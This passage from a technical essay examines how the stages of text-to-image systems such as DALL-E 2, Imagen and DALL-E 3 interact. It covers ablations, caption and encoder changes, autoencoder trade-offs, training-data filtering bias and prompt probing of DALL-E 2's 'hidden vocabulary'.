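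The two rows of the table are also a clean replacement test, because OpenAI trained the prior and decoder separately and could swap the prior without changing the decoder. Swapping it changed variety by about eight points, caption match by four and realism by two. Only the change in variety is clearly larger than the margins of error. This fits the design, in which the prior determines what the picture contains and the decoder how well it is drawn.

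### Why guidance narrows GLIDE's pictures more

A standard identity from statistics makes the division of labour precise. Let f be some measurable feature of a picture, such as the height of the camera. For a given caption y and image embedding z,

Var(f | y) = Var( E[f | z, y] | y ) + E[ Var(f | z, y) | y ]

The first term on the right is the variety between embeddings, and the second is the variety among pictures drawn from the same embedding. Guiding the decoder mainly shrinks the second term. GLIDE has no z, so guidance acts on all of its variety. The identity doesn't guarantee this difference, because a guided decoder could also shift the averages in the first term, but it is consistent with the measurements, in which raising the guidance scale worsened GLIDE's FID much more than DALL-E 2's.

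A test of artistic quality gave the same result. Ramesh and colleagues had GPT-3, a language model, write 512 captions for artworks, and scored the resulting pictures with a model trained on human ratings of photographs. Guidance raised the scores of both GLIDE and DALL-E 2, but it lowered recall only for GLIDE. Recall measures how much of the variety in the training data the generated pictures cover.

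In that test the team guided only DALL-E 2's decoder, because guiding the prior "hurt results", but they didn't explain why it did. One possible reason is that guiding the prior would shrink the first term of the identity, where most of the variety is, though a loss of variety would not by itself make individual pictures uglier. Another is that guidance, which overshoots the ordinary prediction, pushed the embeddings outside the region that real images occupy, and the decoder had trained only on embeddings of real images.

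Google's Imagen generator had a similar problem with pixel values. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, found that strong guidance pushed the predicted values outside the range of the training images. Each denoising step then worked from an input unlike any in training, and the pictures came out garish or sometimes blank. They fixed this with dynamic thresholding, which rescales the values into the permitted range at every step. The same fix would be harder to apply to a prior, because pixel values have a known range but the boundary of the region of plausible embeddings is unknown.

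DALL-E 2 makes a gentler adjustment when it chooses between two candidate embeddings. Both are ordinary outputs of the prior, so the chosen embedding is always one that the prior could have drawn.

### Variations, blends and edits

Ramesh and colleagues turned DALL-E 2 into an image editor by removing the caption and the prior and giving the decoder embeddings from another source. They represented an existing picture by its CLIP embedding z and a noise pattern x_T, which holds whatever the embedding leaves out. They found x_T by running the decoder's denoising backwards. The decoder can reconstruct the picture from z and x_T together. If the sampler adds fresh noise along the way, the result is a variation, which differs more from the original as more noise is added.

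To blend two pictures, the team rotated from one embedding to the other:

z(θ) = [ sin((1 − θ)ω) · z₁ + sin(θω) · z₂ ] / sin ω

Here ω is the angle between the embeddings z₁ and z₂, and θ runs from 0 to 1. The images decoded from the intermediate embeddings mixed the content and style of both originals.

Text-guided edits, such as the modernised Victorian house, used the same kind of rotation. The team also turned an adult lion into a cub and a winter landscape into an autumn one, usually by rotating between a quarter and half of the way. The edits also worked when the researchers replaced the description of the original picture with "a photo" or left it out.

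Variations were easy to predict from the design, because the decoder was trained to draw a picture from the embedding of a real image, and a variation is that task with different noise. It was harder to predict which details would stay fixed, so the team investigated by removing parts of the embedding. With only the 20 most important of the embedding's independent directions, one still life came out as some food and perhaps a container. The tomatoes and the bottle became recognisable only as the researchers restored more directions.

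Blending was less certain to work, because the decoder never trained on embeddings halfway between those of two pictures. The decoder could have scored well on real embeddings and still produced nonsense from blended ones. But researchers had already blended pictures this way with older generators, so a forecaster who knew that work would have thought blending worth trying.

The text edits were the hardest to predict. CLIP's training only requires a caption to be closer to its own image than to others. It does not require the change from "winter" to "fall" to have the same direction in text embeddings as in image embeddings. The FID of 16.55, which came from treating text embeddings as image embeddings, also gave reason to doubt that the edits would work. One plausible explanation for why they did is that text embeddings differ from image embeddings by a roughly constant offset. Subtracting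 one text embedding from another would cancel the offset, but feeding a text embedding straight to the decoder would not.

At least two earlier generators trained on CLIP image embeddings had turned out to accept text embeddings as well. A forecaster could therefore have proposed text edits and given them a fair chance of working, but would have had little basis for estimating how often they would succeed. The paper shows four examples of these edits and gives no success rate, so their reliability is still hard to judge.

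### Replacing the text encoder

Imagen appeared a few weeks after DALL-E 2 and used neither CLIP nor a prior. Saharia and colleagues instead encoded the caption with T5-XXL, a language model with 4.6 billion parameters trained only on text. A diffusion model generates a 64 × 64 image from the resulting sequence of vectors, and two upsamplers enlarge it. On MS-COCO, Imagen's FID was 7.27, against 10.39 for DALL-E 2. The two systems also differed in training data and sampling methods, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one stage.

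In more controlled internal tests, the team trained versions of Imagen with T5-XXL and with CLIP's text encoder. The two versions had similar scores on MS-COCO, the standard test. The team also compared them on its own DrawBench, a set of 200 difficult prompts in 11 categories, including colours, counting, spatial relations and misspelled words. People preferred the T5-XXL version in every category, a difference that the MS-COCO scores did not show.

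Enlarging the text encoder improved the pictures more than enlarging the diffusion model did. The interface between the two also mattered. With the same text encoder, giving the diffusion model the encoder's whole sequence of vectors worked significantly better than compressing the sequence into one vector.

In a larger experiment three years later, described in *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) trained 27 generators with 12 text encoders. They otherwise followed the Stable Diffusion 2 recipe and used the same 46 million captioned images for every generator. Each generator produced images for 1,600 prompts, and GPT-4o, a model that accepts images, estimated how well each image matched its prompt, from 0 to 1. The generator using CLIP's text encoder scored 0.622 and the one using T5-XXL scored 0.741, in line with Imagen's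 result. CLIP's text encoder is about thirteen times smaller than T5-XXL, so this comparison doesn't show whether size or training method caused the gap.

Newer language models did worse than T5 at first. Mistral-7B, which writes text far better than T5, scored only 0.675. This was because generators normally take the vectors from the encoder's last layer, and the later layers of a model like Mistral specialise in predicting the next word. Taking the vectors from Mistral's fifteenth layer raised the score to 0.725, and averaging all the layers, after putting them on a common scale, raised it to 0.769. The same averaging left T5's score almost unchanged, at 0.747.

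Language models' scores on a related task did not reliably predict how well they worked as text encoders for image generation. Wang and colleagues tested three models that other developers had fine-tuned to represent whole texts as vectors, all of which ranked in the top ten on a public leaderboard for that skill. Two of them beat the models they derived from by about 0.03, but the third, gte-Qwen2, scored 0.482, while its parent, Qwen2-7B, scored 0.683. Wang and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning improved the single summary vector, which the leaderboard tested, at the expense of the vectors for individual words, which the generator uses.

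Changing the guidance scale affected these scores considerably, perhaps more than changing the encoder, so the team fixed the scale at 7.0 for every model. That makes the comparison consistent, but it could favour encoders whose best setting is near 7.

### New captions and longer prompts

For its next generator, DALL-E 3, OpenAI used a T5 text encoder, like Imagen's, and replaced most of the training captions with new ones written by a captioning model it had trained. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues (2023) attributed much of the trouble with following prompts to the original captions. Text from the internet usually names the main subject but omits the background and the positions and colours of objects, and sometimes it is unrelated to the picture.

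They then trained three generators with the same architecture on the same images. The first used the original captions. The other two used 95% synthetic captions, which were short for one generator and highly descriptive for the other. The team scored 50,000 images from each generator by how closely their CLIP embeddings matched those of the captions. Both generators trained on synthetic captions scored slightly higher than the first when the original captions were used for scoring, and markedly higher when descriptive captions were used. Because the architecture and training images were the same, the captions must account for the difference, apart from chance variation between training runs.

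The researchers kept some human captions because a generator can pick up quirks of the captioning model, such as always starting with "a" or ending with a full stop, and then do badly on prompts that lack them. But more synthetic text gave better results, and of the four mixtures, the one with 95% synthetic captions did best. The one with 65% was so far behind that the team abandoned it midway.

A generator trained on long captions works best with long prompts, but most people write short ones. The team therefore added a stage in which GPT-4 expands the prompt. Given "Paying for a quarter-sized pizza with a pizza-sized quarter", GPT-4 described a person at a counter holding a gigantic coin while the cashier hands over a tiny pizza, which left the image model with much less to infer. The table shows the share of DrawBench pictures that a vision-capable version of GPT-4 judged to match the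 original prompt, even when the image model was given the expanded one.

| Generator | Original prompt | Expanded prompt | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 70.4% | 81.0% | 10.6 |
| DALL-E 2 | 49.0% | 52.4% | 3.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 46.9% | 51.1% | 4.2 |

Prompt expansion helped DALL-E 3 about three times as much as DALL-E 2. The test used four pictures for each of 200 prompts, so the gains of the two older systems could be due to chance. A developer who had tested prompt expansion on DALL-E 2 would have seen little reason to build it, because its value depended on how the next generator was trained. The judge did no better than guessing on some kinds of test, including counting.

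Betker and colleagues warned against crediting the captions with all of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2, because the system had many other improvements that they lacked the time or computing power to test separately. For example, they replaced the autoencoder's single-pass decoder, which produces the pixels, with a small diffusion model. This markedly improved fine details such as faces and lettering.

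The captioning model also seems to have passed on its weaknesses. It was unreliable about the relative positions of objects, as was DALL-E 3 when given phrases such as "to the left of". It also invented species names for plants and birds, and DALL-E 3 drew named species poorly. The team attributed DALL-E 3's faults to the captions but didn't test the link by experiment. If they were right, a model used only to prepare training data can cause faults in the finished image generator.

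### The return of the two-stage design

Imagen's success made DALL-E 2's division into a semantic stage and a drawing stage look unnecessary, and most later systems did without it. Some recent systems have brought it back, with a language model as the first component. *BLIP3-o* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system close to DALL-E 2 in structure. A language model converts the prompt into intermediate vectors, a diffusion model generates CLIP image features from them, and a second diffusion model turns those features into a picture. The semantic stage passes 64 vectors per picture to the drawing stage, compared with one in DALL-E 2.

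Chen and colleagues compared three versions, all with the same small language model and about 25 million training images. The version that generates CLIP features by diffusion was the best at following prompts on two benchmarks, while a version that generates the compressed codes of an ordinary autoencoder had the best FID. They trusted the prompt benchmarks over FID, noting that GPT-4o's image generator, which they regarded as state of the art, had a poor FID of around 30 on the same test. The comparison also changes the decoder along with the type of features generated, since the CLIP version decodes with a whole diffusion model and the autoencoder version has only a light decoder.

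The third version removed the randomness from the semantic stage. The language model predicted the CLIP features directly, trained with a squared error. For a prompt y and true features X, the single prediction q that minimises

E[ ‖X − q‖² | y ]

is the average E[X | y]. If half the suitable pictures show a cat facing left and half show it facing right, the best prediction lies between them. The prediction is also the same every time, and BLIP3-o's decoder reconstructs pictures without adding variety of its own, so repeated runs gave nearly identical pictures. DALL-E 2's prior trains with a squared error too, but it starts from random noise, so its embeddings vary. This result supports the earlier explanation of DALL-E 2's variety, because taking the random choice out of the first stage removed nearly all of it.

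BLIP3-o's language model also lets it interpret indirect prompts, such as "An animal with a long nose", without a separate stage to rewrite them. For the final system, the team froze the language model to protect its existing skills and trained only the image part. They left a comparison with training both parts together to later work, so how much the freezing helped is unknown.

GLM-Image, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, uses the same division on a larger scale. According to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-Image uses "semantic tokens"*, a 9-billion-parameter language model writes a sequence of codes that set the content and layout, and a 7-billion-parameter diffusion decoder turns the codes into a picture up to 2048 pixels wide. LMSYS's *Full-Stack Performance Optimization of AR+DiT in SGL-Diffusion* (2026) treats GLM-Image as an example of a wider trend.

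In its model card, Zhipu rates *GLM-Image* level with ordinary latent diffusion models in general quality, and well ahead at drawing text and pictures that require knowledge. This is the developer's comparison between whole systems, so it doesn't isolate the semantic stage. DALL-E 2, by contrast, was bad at drawing text. It produced garbled letters when asked for a sign with the words "deep learning", and Ramesh and colleagues suspected that CLIP's embedding doesn't record spelling precisely. Given GLM-Image's results, a semantic first stage evidently doesn't have to cause that fault. A sequence of codes with a layout can hold the letters of a sign, which a single embedding trained to match captions may not keep.

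### When the other stages change too

Removing a stage from a finished pipeline shows how much the remaining stages rely on it, but it also gives them input unlike what they were trained on. Retraining them avoids this problem, but they then learn to do some of the missing stage's work, so the experiment compares two different pipelines and no longer describes the original one. A company deciding whether to build a prior needs the retrained comparison, while an engineer investigating a fault in a released product learns more from a test that leaves the other stages unchanged.

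Results from one pipeline also may not hold for another. Ramesh and colleagues found no benefit in giving the caption to DALL-E 2's upsamplers, whereas Saharia and colleagues found it critical for Imagen's. Differences between the upsamplers could explain the disagreement. Imagen's had attention layers for processing the caption, used strong guidance, and were trained on small images with varying amounts of added noise. The caption can add more information when the small image is noisier. DALL-E 2's upsamplers had neither attention layers nor guidance.

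To measure such dependence directly, a researcher would have to test two components together, each alone, and neither. If S is the score, the interaction between components A and B is

S(A and B) − S(A only) − S(B only) + S(neither)

The interaction between two stages is zero when their contributions simply add up. The DALL-E 3 experiments come close to measuring it, since they compare several generators with and without prompt expansion, but those generators differ in much more than their training captions. A full test would train otherwise identical generators on old and new captions and try each with short and expanded prompts.

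The number of combinations doubles with every component, so testing all combinations of ten components would require 1,024 versions. Wang and colleagues trained 27 generators, each of which occupied 32 high-end processors for about a week. That is more than 16 processor-years in total, for models that were small by current standards. Because training takes so much computing time, researchers rarely train the same version twice, which makes it hard to distinguish a small effect of a stage from random variation between training runs.

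## Experiments that improve one stage and measure the whole

Retraining a generator for every change to one of its stages takes a lot of computation. Researchers can instead correct one stage's output by hand, run the later stages on the corrected version, and see whether the final result improves. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017) did this in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* with a pipeline that wrote captions for pictures, the reverse of DALL-E 2's task.

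### Correcting a captioning system by hand

The pipeline had three separately trained stages. A visual detector listed words that applied to the picture, drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000, and scored each one. A language model with no access to the picture turned the list into the 500 most likely captions. A reranker compared those captions with the picture and chose one.

Paid online workers first rated the pipeline's captions for 1,000 photographs. A caption counted as satisfactory if most of its raters gave it 4 or 5 out of 5, and 57.8% of the captions passed. Workers then corrected each stage's output. They added missing objects and activities to the detector's word list and removed wrong ones. They struck out the language model's captions that made no sense or read badly, without seeing the picture, because the model doesn't receive the picture either. They also chose the best of the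 reranker's top ten captions. After each correction, the researchers ran the rest of the pipeline and had workers rate the new captions.

| Corrected stage | Satisfactory captions | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 18% |
| Language model | 59.3% | 3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 27% |
| All three | 86.9% | 50% |

The reranker was the most worthwhile stage to improve, although the system's designers had expected it to be the detector. Because the reranker is the last stage, corrections to it reach the user directly, while the benefit of correcting an earlier stage can be lost in later ones. But the reranker can only choose among the captions it receives, and for 19.2% of the photographs, most workers found no good caption in the top ten.

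The three separate gains add up to 27.5 percentage points, close to the 29.1 points gained by correcting everything, so on average the stages hardly seem to interact. For the detector, correcting only the objects raised the share of satisfactory captions to 69.1%, slightly more than correcting both objects and activities did, while correcting only the activities lowered it to 57.1%. These differences amount to about ten photographs in a thousand and could be chance, but individual captions suggest a cause. Even with the right activity in its list, the language model sometimes wrote nonsense such as "A woman holding an office".

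One photograph showed a teddy bear wearing glasses. The detector correctly listed the bear, the keyboard and the glasses, though it gave "glasses" a score of only 0.63. It also gave "computer" a score of 0.91, although there was no computer in the picture, and the caption was "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer". The correction removed "computer" and raised the scores of the other words to 1.0. The new caption was worse, because it described a person in glasses holding a teddy bear, and there was no person in the picture. The language model gave a low probability to a bear wearing glasses and a higher one to a person wearing them. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, suggest that the higher score for "glasses" was partly responsible, since it favoured sentences that mention them.

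It can also be unclear which stage to correct. The pipeline captioned another photograph "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although there was no blender. The detector had given "blender" a score of only 0.57, and the language model had ranked the sentence 108th out of 500, but the reranker still chose it. Kästner and colleagues trace such problems to a lack of specifications. In a program that computes taxes, the rules determine the correct output of every component, so repairing one component should not make a correct tax return wrong. A learned model usually has no such rules, only an average score on test examples, and it may have learned to compensate for common mistakes in its input.

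The method of Nushi and colleagues works only when people can read what one stage passes to the next. Workers could correct the expanded prompts that GPT-4 writes for DALL-E 3, but not the 1,024 numbers of a CLIP embedding. Hand correction also simulates a nearly perfect stage, while developers can usually improve a stage only slightly. Nushi and colleagues also left the later stages unchanged, so their experiment doesn't show whether retraining the language model on cleaner word lists would have prevented the teddy bear error.

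### When retraining the later stages isn't enough

*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) showed that retraining doesn't always help. It defines a self-defeating improvement as a change that improves a model on its own test but worsens at least one model that depends on it, even after developers retrain all the dependent models on the new outputs.

They explain how this can happen by splitting the later model's error into three parts. Let L(w) be the error of the trained later model w, and L* the lowest error that any model could achieve with the original input. Then

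L(w) − L* = [ L(w†) − L* ] + [ L(w_H) − L(w†) ] + [ L(w) − L(w_H) ]

Here w† is the best conceivable later model for the outputs it receives, and w_H is the best one of the type that the developers chose to train. The bracketed terms have these names:

- The upstream error is the damage that the earlier model does to the information. A model may get better at telling cats from dogs by giving all dogs nearly the same representation, which ruins it for a later model that identifies breeds.
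- The downstream approximation error arises because the chosen type of later model is too simple for the outputs it receives.
- The downstream estimation error arises because the later model has limited training data and imperfect training.

Improving the earlier model can increase any of these terms. In the example of the two cubes, the information missing from the embedding is an upstream error.

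An example, simplified from one of theirs, shows how the approximation error can grow. Suppose three equally common kinds of object have true positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line. The objects at 0 and 2 are green and those at 1 are red. The first model estimates the positions, and the second uses those estimates to guess the colours by cutting the line at a single point. The old version of the first model wrongly puts the objects from position 2 at −1, so all the green objects are to the left of the red ones and one cut separates them perfectly. A new version gets every position right, but this puts the red objects between the green ones, and the best single cut gets a third of the colours wrong. A second model that could make two cuts would get every colour right.

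When a later model depends on two earlier ones, improving one of the earlier models can also make the later model worse, because their errors may have been cancelling out. Wu and colleagues constructed a case where the later model made perfect predictions from two flawed models and got worse when one of them became perfect.

They also found self-defeating improvements in a more realistic system, which detects cars and pedestrians with two side-by-side cameras. The first stage estimates disparity, the distance by which each point shifts between the left and right pictures. Depth is a constant divided by disparity, so a small error in disparity hardly matters for a nearby object but can misplace a distant one by metres. The team trained one version of this stage to minimise errors in depth and another to minimise errors in disparity. They judged both by disparity error, and the second version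 did better, with 1.21 against 1.28. Then they trained two kinds of detector on the outputs of each version. The table gives average precision, a score out of 100 that is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms.

| Detector | Cars, old first stage | Cars, improved first stage | Pedestrians, old first stage | Pedestrians, improved first stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
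| Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 | 34.4 | 27.6 |
| Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 | 43.0 | 43.1 |

Car detection became slightly worse with both detectors. Wu and colleagues attribute this to upstream error. The new disparity model was more accurate within 20 metres (an error of 1.21 instead of 1.32) but less accurate beyond that (about 1.2 instead of 1.1), and most cars in the data are far away. The losses are only about one point and each combination has a single figure, so it is hard to rule out chance.

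The test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where disparity had improved, so the large drop for pedestrians needs another explanation. The detectors had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose shapes had become noisier. When the team trained the detectors only on nearby pedestrians, the new disparity model raised Point-RCNN's score from 30.5 to 34.2 and Frustum PointNet's from 44.1 to 46.1. Point-RCNN's score was still slightly below the 34.4 it had achieved before any of the changes.

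The new disparity model was better by the measure it was trained on, but a test of depth at long range might have ranked it below the old one. That is a fair explanation of what went wrong with the cars. It doesn't explain the result for pedestrians, because the new model improved disparity on the pedestrians themselves and the detector still could not use the improvement.

### A filter that changed who appears in the pictures

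A similar problem arose when OpenAI prepared DALL-E 2. To keep the system from producing violent or sexual pictures, OpenAI trained classifiers to recognise such images and removed the ones they flagged from the training data. It set the classifiers to miss as few of these images as possible, so most of the images removed, about 5% of the data, were harmless.

To check the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained two GLIDE models with the same settings, one on the original data and one on the filtered data. The model trained on filtered data produced less explicit material, as intended. But it also produced almost only men for the prompt "a ceo", whereas the model trained on the original data produced a smaller majority of men.

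The team then counted words in the captions and found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suggested that the original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers may have been biased. The difference in word frequency explains the direction of the change but not its size. If the two words had been equally common at first, the filter would have left about 48 uses of "woman" for every 52 of "man", yet the generated chief executives were almost all male. The filter may have removed business pictures of women at a higher rate than other pictures of women. Guidance could also have enlarged the imbalance, since it pushes pictures towards what is typical for the prompt.

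OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some images more weight in training. In its example, half of the images show cats and half show dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Two thirds of the remaining images show cats. Counting each dog image twice in the training loss restores the balance.

In the real data nobody knows in advance which groups have lost images. OpenAI therefore trained another classifier to guess whether an image x came from the original or the filtered dataset, with equal numbers from each, and used its answer to set the weight:

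weight(x) = P(original | x) / P(filtered | x)

In the toy example, dogs make up 1/2 of the original data and 1/3 of the filtered data, so a dog image has a weight of 1.5. Cats make up 1/2 and 2/3, so a cat image has a weight of 0.75. A dog image again counts twice as much as a cat image.

This works only if the classifier isn't too accurate. A classifier that had learned the filter's exact rule would give every surviving image the same weight, because all of them are overrepresented in the filtered data by the same factor, and so nothing would change. OpenAI used a simple classifier on top of a small CLIP model so that it would learn broad categories, such as dogs, rather than the filter's decision about each image.

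With the weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" changed by only about 1%. After further training with the weights, the GLIDE model's pictures for the biased examples were much closer to those of the model trained on unfiltered data. The method restores only the original balance, which already favoured men for "a ceo", so any bias in the released product has to be measured separately.

A developer who tested only how much violent and sexual material the filter caught would have had no warning of its effect on images of chief executives. Counting words before and after filtering, which took OpenAI only a few minutes, would have shown the direction of the effect.

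The team also removed near-copies of images from the training data. For a few hundred of 50,000 training captions, an earlier internal model had reproduced the training image almost exactly, usually when the data contained many near-copies of it. The removal deleted almost a quarter of the dataset, and the team worried that this would lower quality. But people slightly preferred the new model's pictures, and it reproduced no training image in the same test.

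### Autoencoders that copy better and generate worse

In generators built like Stable Diffusion, developers can test the autoencoder on its own by compressing real images to codes, rebuilding them, and measuring how much the results differ from the originals. Intuitively, a more faithful autoencoder should lead to better pictures.

Yao, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Reconstruction vs. Generation*, found the opposite. They trained three autoencoders that differed in how many numbers they stored at each position of the compressed grid, then trained generators on each one's codes. They used ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and the generators worked from subject labels instead of captions. Reconstruction FID compares rebuilt images with the originals, and generation FID compares newly generated images with real ones.

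| Numbers per position | Reconstruction FID | Generation FID, small generator | Generation FID, large generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.43 | 21.20 | 8.80 |
| 32 | 0.24 | 31.90 | 11.20 |
| 64 | 0.18 | 45.81 | 16.51 |

As reconstruction improved, generation became much worse. All the generators were trained for the same number of passes through the data, so the comparison shows the results of a fixed amount of training and is weaker evidence of the best possible result. Larger generators narrowed the gap between 16 and 32 numbers, but it was still noticeable with 1.6 billion parameters.

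Xu, He and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in publicly available autoencoders. For *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID*, they trained generators of two sizes on the codes of 13 such autoencoders. The autoencoders that reproduced pixels most accurately tended to have the worst generation FID, with a correlation of about −0.8 between pixel error and generation FID. Reconstruction FID predicted almost nothing about generation FID. These autoencoders differ in many ways, and the developers of several had deliberately given up some accuracy to make generation easier, which probably accounts for part of the correlation. The comparison by Yao and colleagues is cleaner because it varies only the size of the code.

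According to Xu and colleagues, the conflict arises because diffusion models produce new images partly by interpolating between training examples. An autoencoder trained only for reconstruction benefits from keeping the codes of different images far apart, because the decoder is then less likely to confuse them. But this leaves gaps between the codes, and a code that the generator produces in a gap doesn't correspond to any sensible image.

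This suggested a different test, which finds the nearest code z′ from another image for each image's code z, decodes the midpoint (z + z′)/2, and computes the FID of the resulting pictures. This FID had a correlation of about 0.85 with generation FID. The test uses only the autoencoder, yet it predicts fairly well how a generator trained on that autoencoder will perform. So the conflict is surprising to a developer who tests reconstruction, as nearly everyone did, but a test that resembles the autoencoder's eventual use can predict it from that stage alone.

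Fang, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *A Latent Distribution Perspective on Evaluating and Improving Latent Generative Models*, studied the mismatch between codes that come from real images and codes that come from the generator. The decoder trains on the former and works on the latter, much like DALL-E 2's decoder with its embeddings. Under simplifying assumptions, including that both sets of codes follow bell curves, they proved that

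√(generation FID) ≤ √(reconstruction FID) + K · √(code distance)

The code distance applies the FID formula to the codes, and K limits how much the decoder and the classifier used in FID can magnify a small difference between codes. Like the divergence bound for chains, this inequality adds up the errors of the stages. It also shows why reconstruction alone is a poor measure of the whole system, since the second term can be large when the first is tiny.

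Their own test adds noise to a real image's code, uses the generator to remove it, and decodes the result. With a lot of noise, this test ranked systems almost exactly as generation FID did (a rank correlation of 0.99). It is more accurate than the midpoint test, but it needs a trained generator, so developers cannot use it to find problems before the stages are joined.

### Remedies for the conflict

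Yao and colleagues kept the large codes but added a loss to the autoencoder's training that rewards codes for resembling the features of DINOv2, an existing model that recognises the content of images. With 64 numbers per position, the small generator's FID fell from 45.81 to 29.86, while reconstruction FID rose only from 0.18 to 0.23. With 32 numbers, the generator's FID fell from 31.90 to 19.93, better than the 21.20 it reached with the smallest code without this loss. The codes were as large as before, so their size alone can't have caused the generator's poor results.

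*Rethinking the Reconstruction-Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about autoencoders whose encoder is a frozen recognition model. A diffusion model weights errors in every direction of the code equally, but the decoder tolerates large errors in some directions and only tiny ones in others. Two codes can therefore hold the same information but differ greatly in how much damage a typical generation error does.

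Other remedies adjust an existing autoencoder. *GuaVAE* (2026) fine-tunes Stable Diffusion's autoencoder for generation. A new generator trained on the adjusted codes reached an FID of 22.53, compared with 37.02 on the original codes, while reconstruction FID worsened slightly, from 0.71 to 0.75. A stronger adjustment lowered generation FID further, to 21.02, but worsened reconstruction FID to 0.80. Fang and colleagues keep the encoder and generator fixed and retrain the decoder on codes from real images, after the generator has partly remade those codes. Each code still belongs to a known image, so the decoder can learn to recover that image despite the generator's errors. This improved generation for every size of generator they tried.

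An autoencoder whose codes suit generation can have flaws that the usual tests miss. *A Tilted Seesaw* (2026) warns that such an autoencoder may distort the conditions that a user wants the picture to obey, making controlled generation difficult even when ordinary samples look excellent. Similarly, a photo editor that can't reproduce a face accurately may alter it while changing the background.

### Training the stages together

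People often attribute this problem to training the stages separately. They argue that if developers trained the whole pipeline at once, training would adjust every stage to reduce the final error, and no stage could improve at the expense of the rest.

Wu and colleagues list practical obstacles to joint training. Another company may own one of the models, the training software may be incompatible, or the data may be in different places. Some models need updates every few hours, and others are too expensive to retrain that often. One model may serve thousands of others with conflicting requirements. Some stages, including certain kinds of decision tree, block the usual training signal. Wu and colleagues conclude that joint training is "not a panacea". It would not have prevented OpenAI's problem with chief executives either, because the filter had changed the data that a joint system would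 have learned to match.

Even when joint training is possible, the simplest version fails. When developers train the encoder on the diffusion loss, the codes of all images shrink to nearly a single point, according to *Diffusion As Self-Distillation* (2025). The reason is visible in the loss for predicting a clean code z from its noisy version zₜ:

E‖f(zₜ) − z‖² = E‖f(zₜ) − E[z | zₜ]‖² + E Var(z | zₜ)

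The first term on the right is the generator's avoidable error. The second is the uncertainty about the code that would remain even with a perfect generator. This uncertainty is constant if the encoder is fixed, but an encoder that learns from this loss can reduce it by making all codes alike. If every image has the same code, the generator can predict it perfectly and the loss falls to zero, but the code contains no information about the image. *SpeeDiff* (2026) describes this collapse and counters it with an additional loss on the decoded pixels, which penalises uninformative codes.

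In *GenFirst*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found another way to prevent the collapse. Autoencoders of this kind give each image a small cloud of possible codes rather than one code. One part of the standard penalty pulls the clouds towards a common centre, and another, the entropy, keeps them from shrinking to points. Developers usually give this penalty a weight of about one millionth. Adding the generator's loss greatly strengthens the inward pull but leaves the entropy as weak as before. The collapse stopped when Zheng and colleagues gave the entropy the same weight as the generator's loss.

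Improving generation still made reconstruction worse. With a generator that predicts codes one after another, raising the weight of the generator's loss from 0 to 1 improved generation FID from 120.60 to 8.06 but worsened reconstruction FID from 0.53 to 4.20. Enlarging the codes, the autoencoder or the generator did not remove this trade-off. Training in two phases helped most. The generator's loss had a high weight for the first 500 passes through the data, then a lower weight for another 140 so that the autoencoder could recover detail.

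| Training (generator that predicts codes one after another) | Generation FID | Reconstruction FID |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 36.33 | 0.53 |
| Joint, simplest version | 294.90 | 0.70 |
| Joint, with entropy and ordering | 5.10 | 1.26 |

Generation became about seven times better by this measure, while reconstruction FID more than doubled. Zheng and colleagues say their method reduces the trade-off but does not eliminate it.

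With a diffusion-type generator called SiT, joint training alone failed, giving a generation FID of 92.38. The benefit appeared only when the team froze the jointly trained autoencoder and trained a new SiT on its codes. That gave an FID of 3.57, compared with 7.90 for the same generator on the original autoencoder's codes. Pixel accuracy fell slightly, although reconstruction FID improved from 0.74 to 0.57. With the other generator, freezing the autoencoder and starting again raised FID only from 5.10 to 5.67. In both cases, most of the gain came from codes that are easier to generate, and a generator trained separately could use them.

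## Prompt tests of the finished system

Few of the people who studied DALL-E 2 in 2022 could remove, replace or correct one of its stages. OpenAI let outsiders type a prompt and sent back finished pictures, so researchers learned about the system by choosing prompts carefully and comparing the results.

### The hidden vocabulary

DALL-E 2 usually drew garbled letters when a prompt called for writing. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, Daras and Dimakis (2022) copied these letters from the pictures and used them as new prompts. A picture made from the prompt "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles" contained "Vicootes", which produced vegetables, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais", which produced birds. Another run of the same prompt gave "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", which produced insects. When they joined the bird and insect strings with the word "eating",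 some of the pictures showed birds eating insects. They concluded that DALL-E 2 seemed to have a hidden vocabulary.

Some strings were much more consistent than others. The bird string was the most robust, although it sometimes produced flying insects when the prompt also asked for a style. The insect string produced insects in about half of the pictures and mostly other animals in the rest. Daras and Dimakis said that good strings took a lot of experimentation to find and that some lettering led only to random pictures, but they didn't report how many strings they had tried, so coincidence is hard to rule out. If a meaningless string has a 5% chance of producing pictures that seem to fit the original caption, a person who tries 20 has a 64% chance of finding at least one that does.

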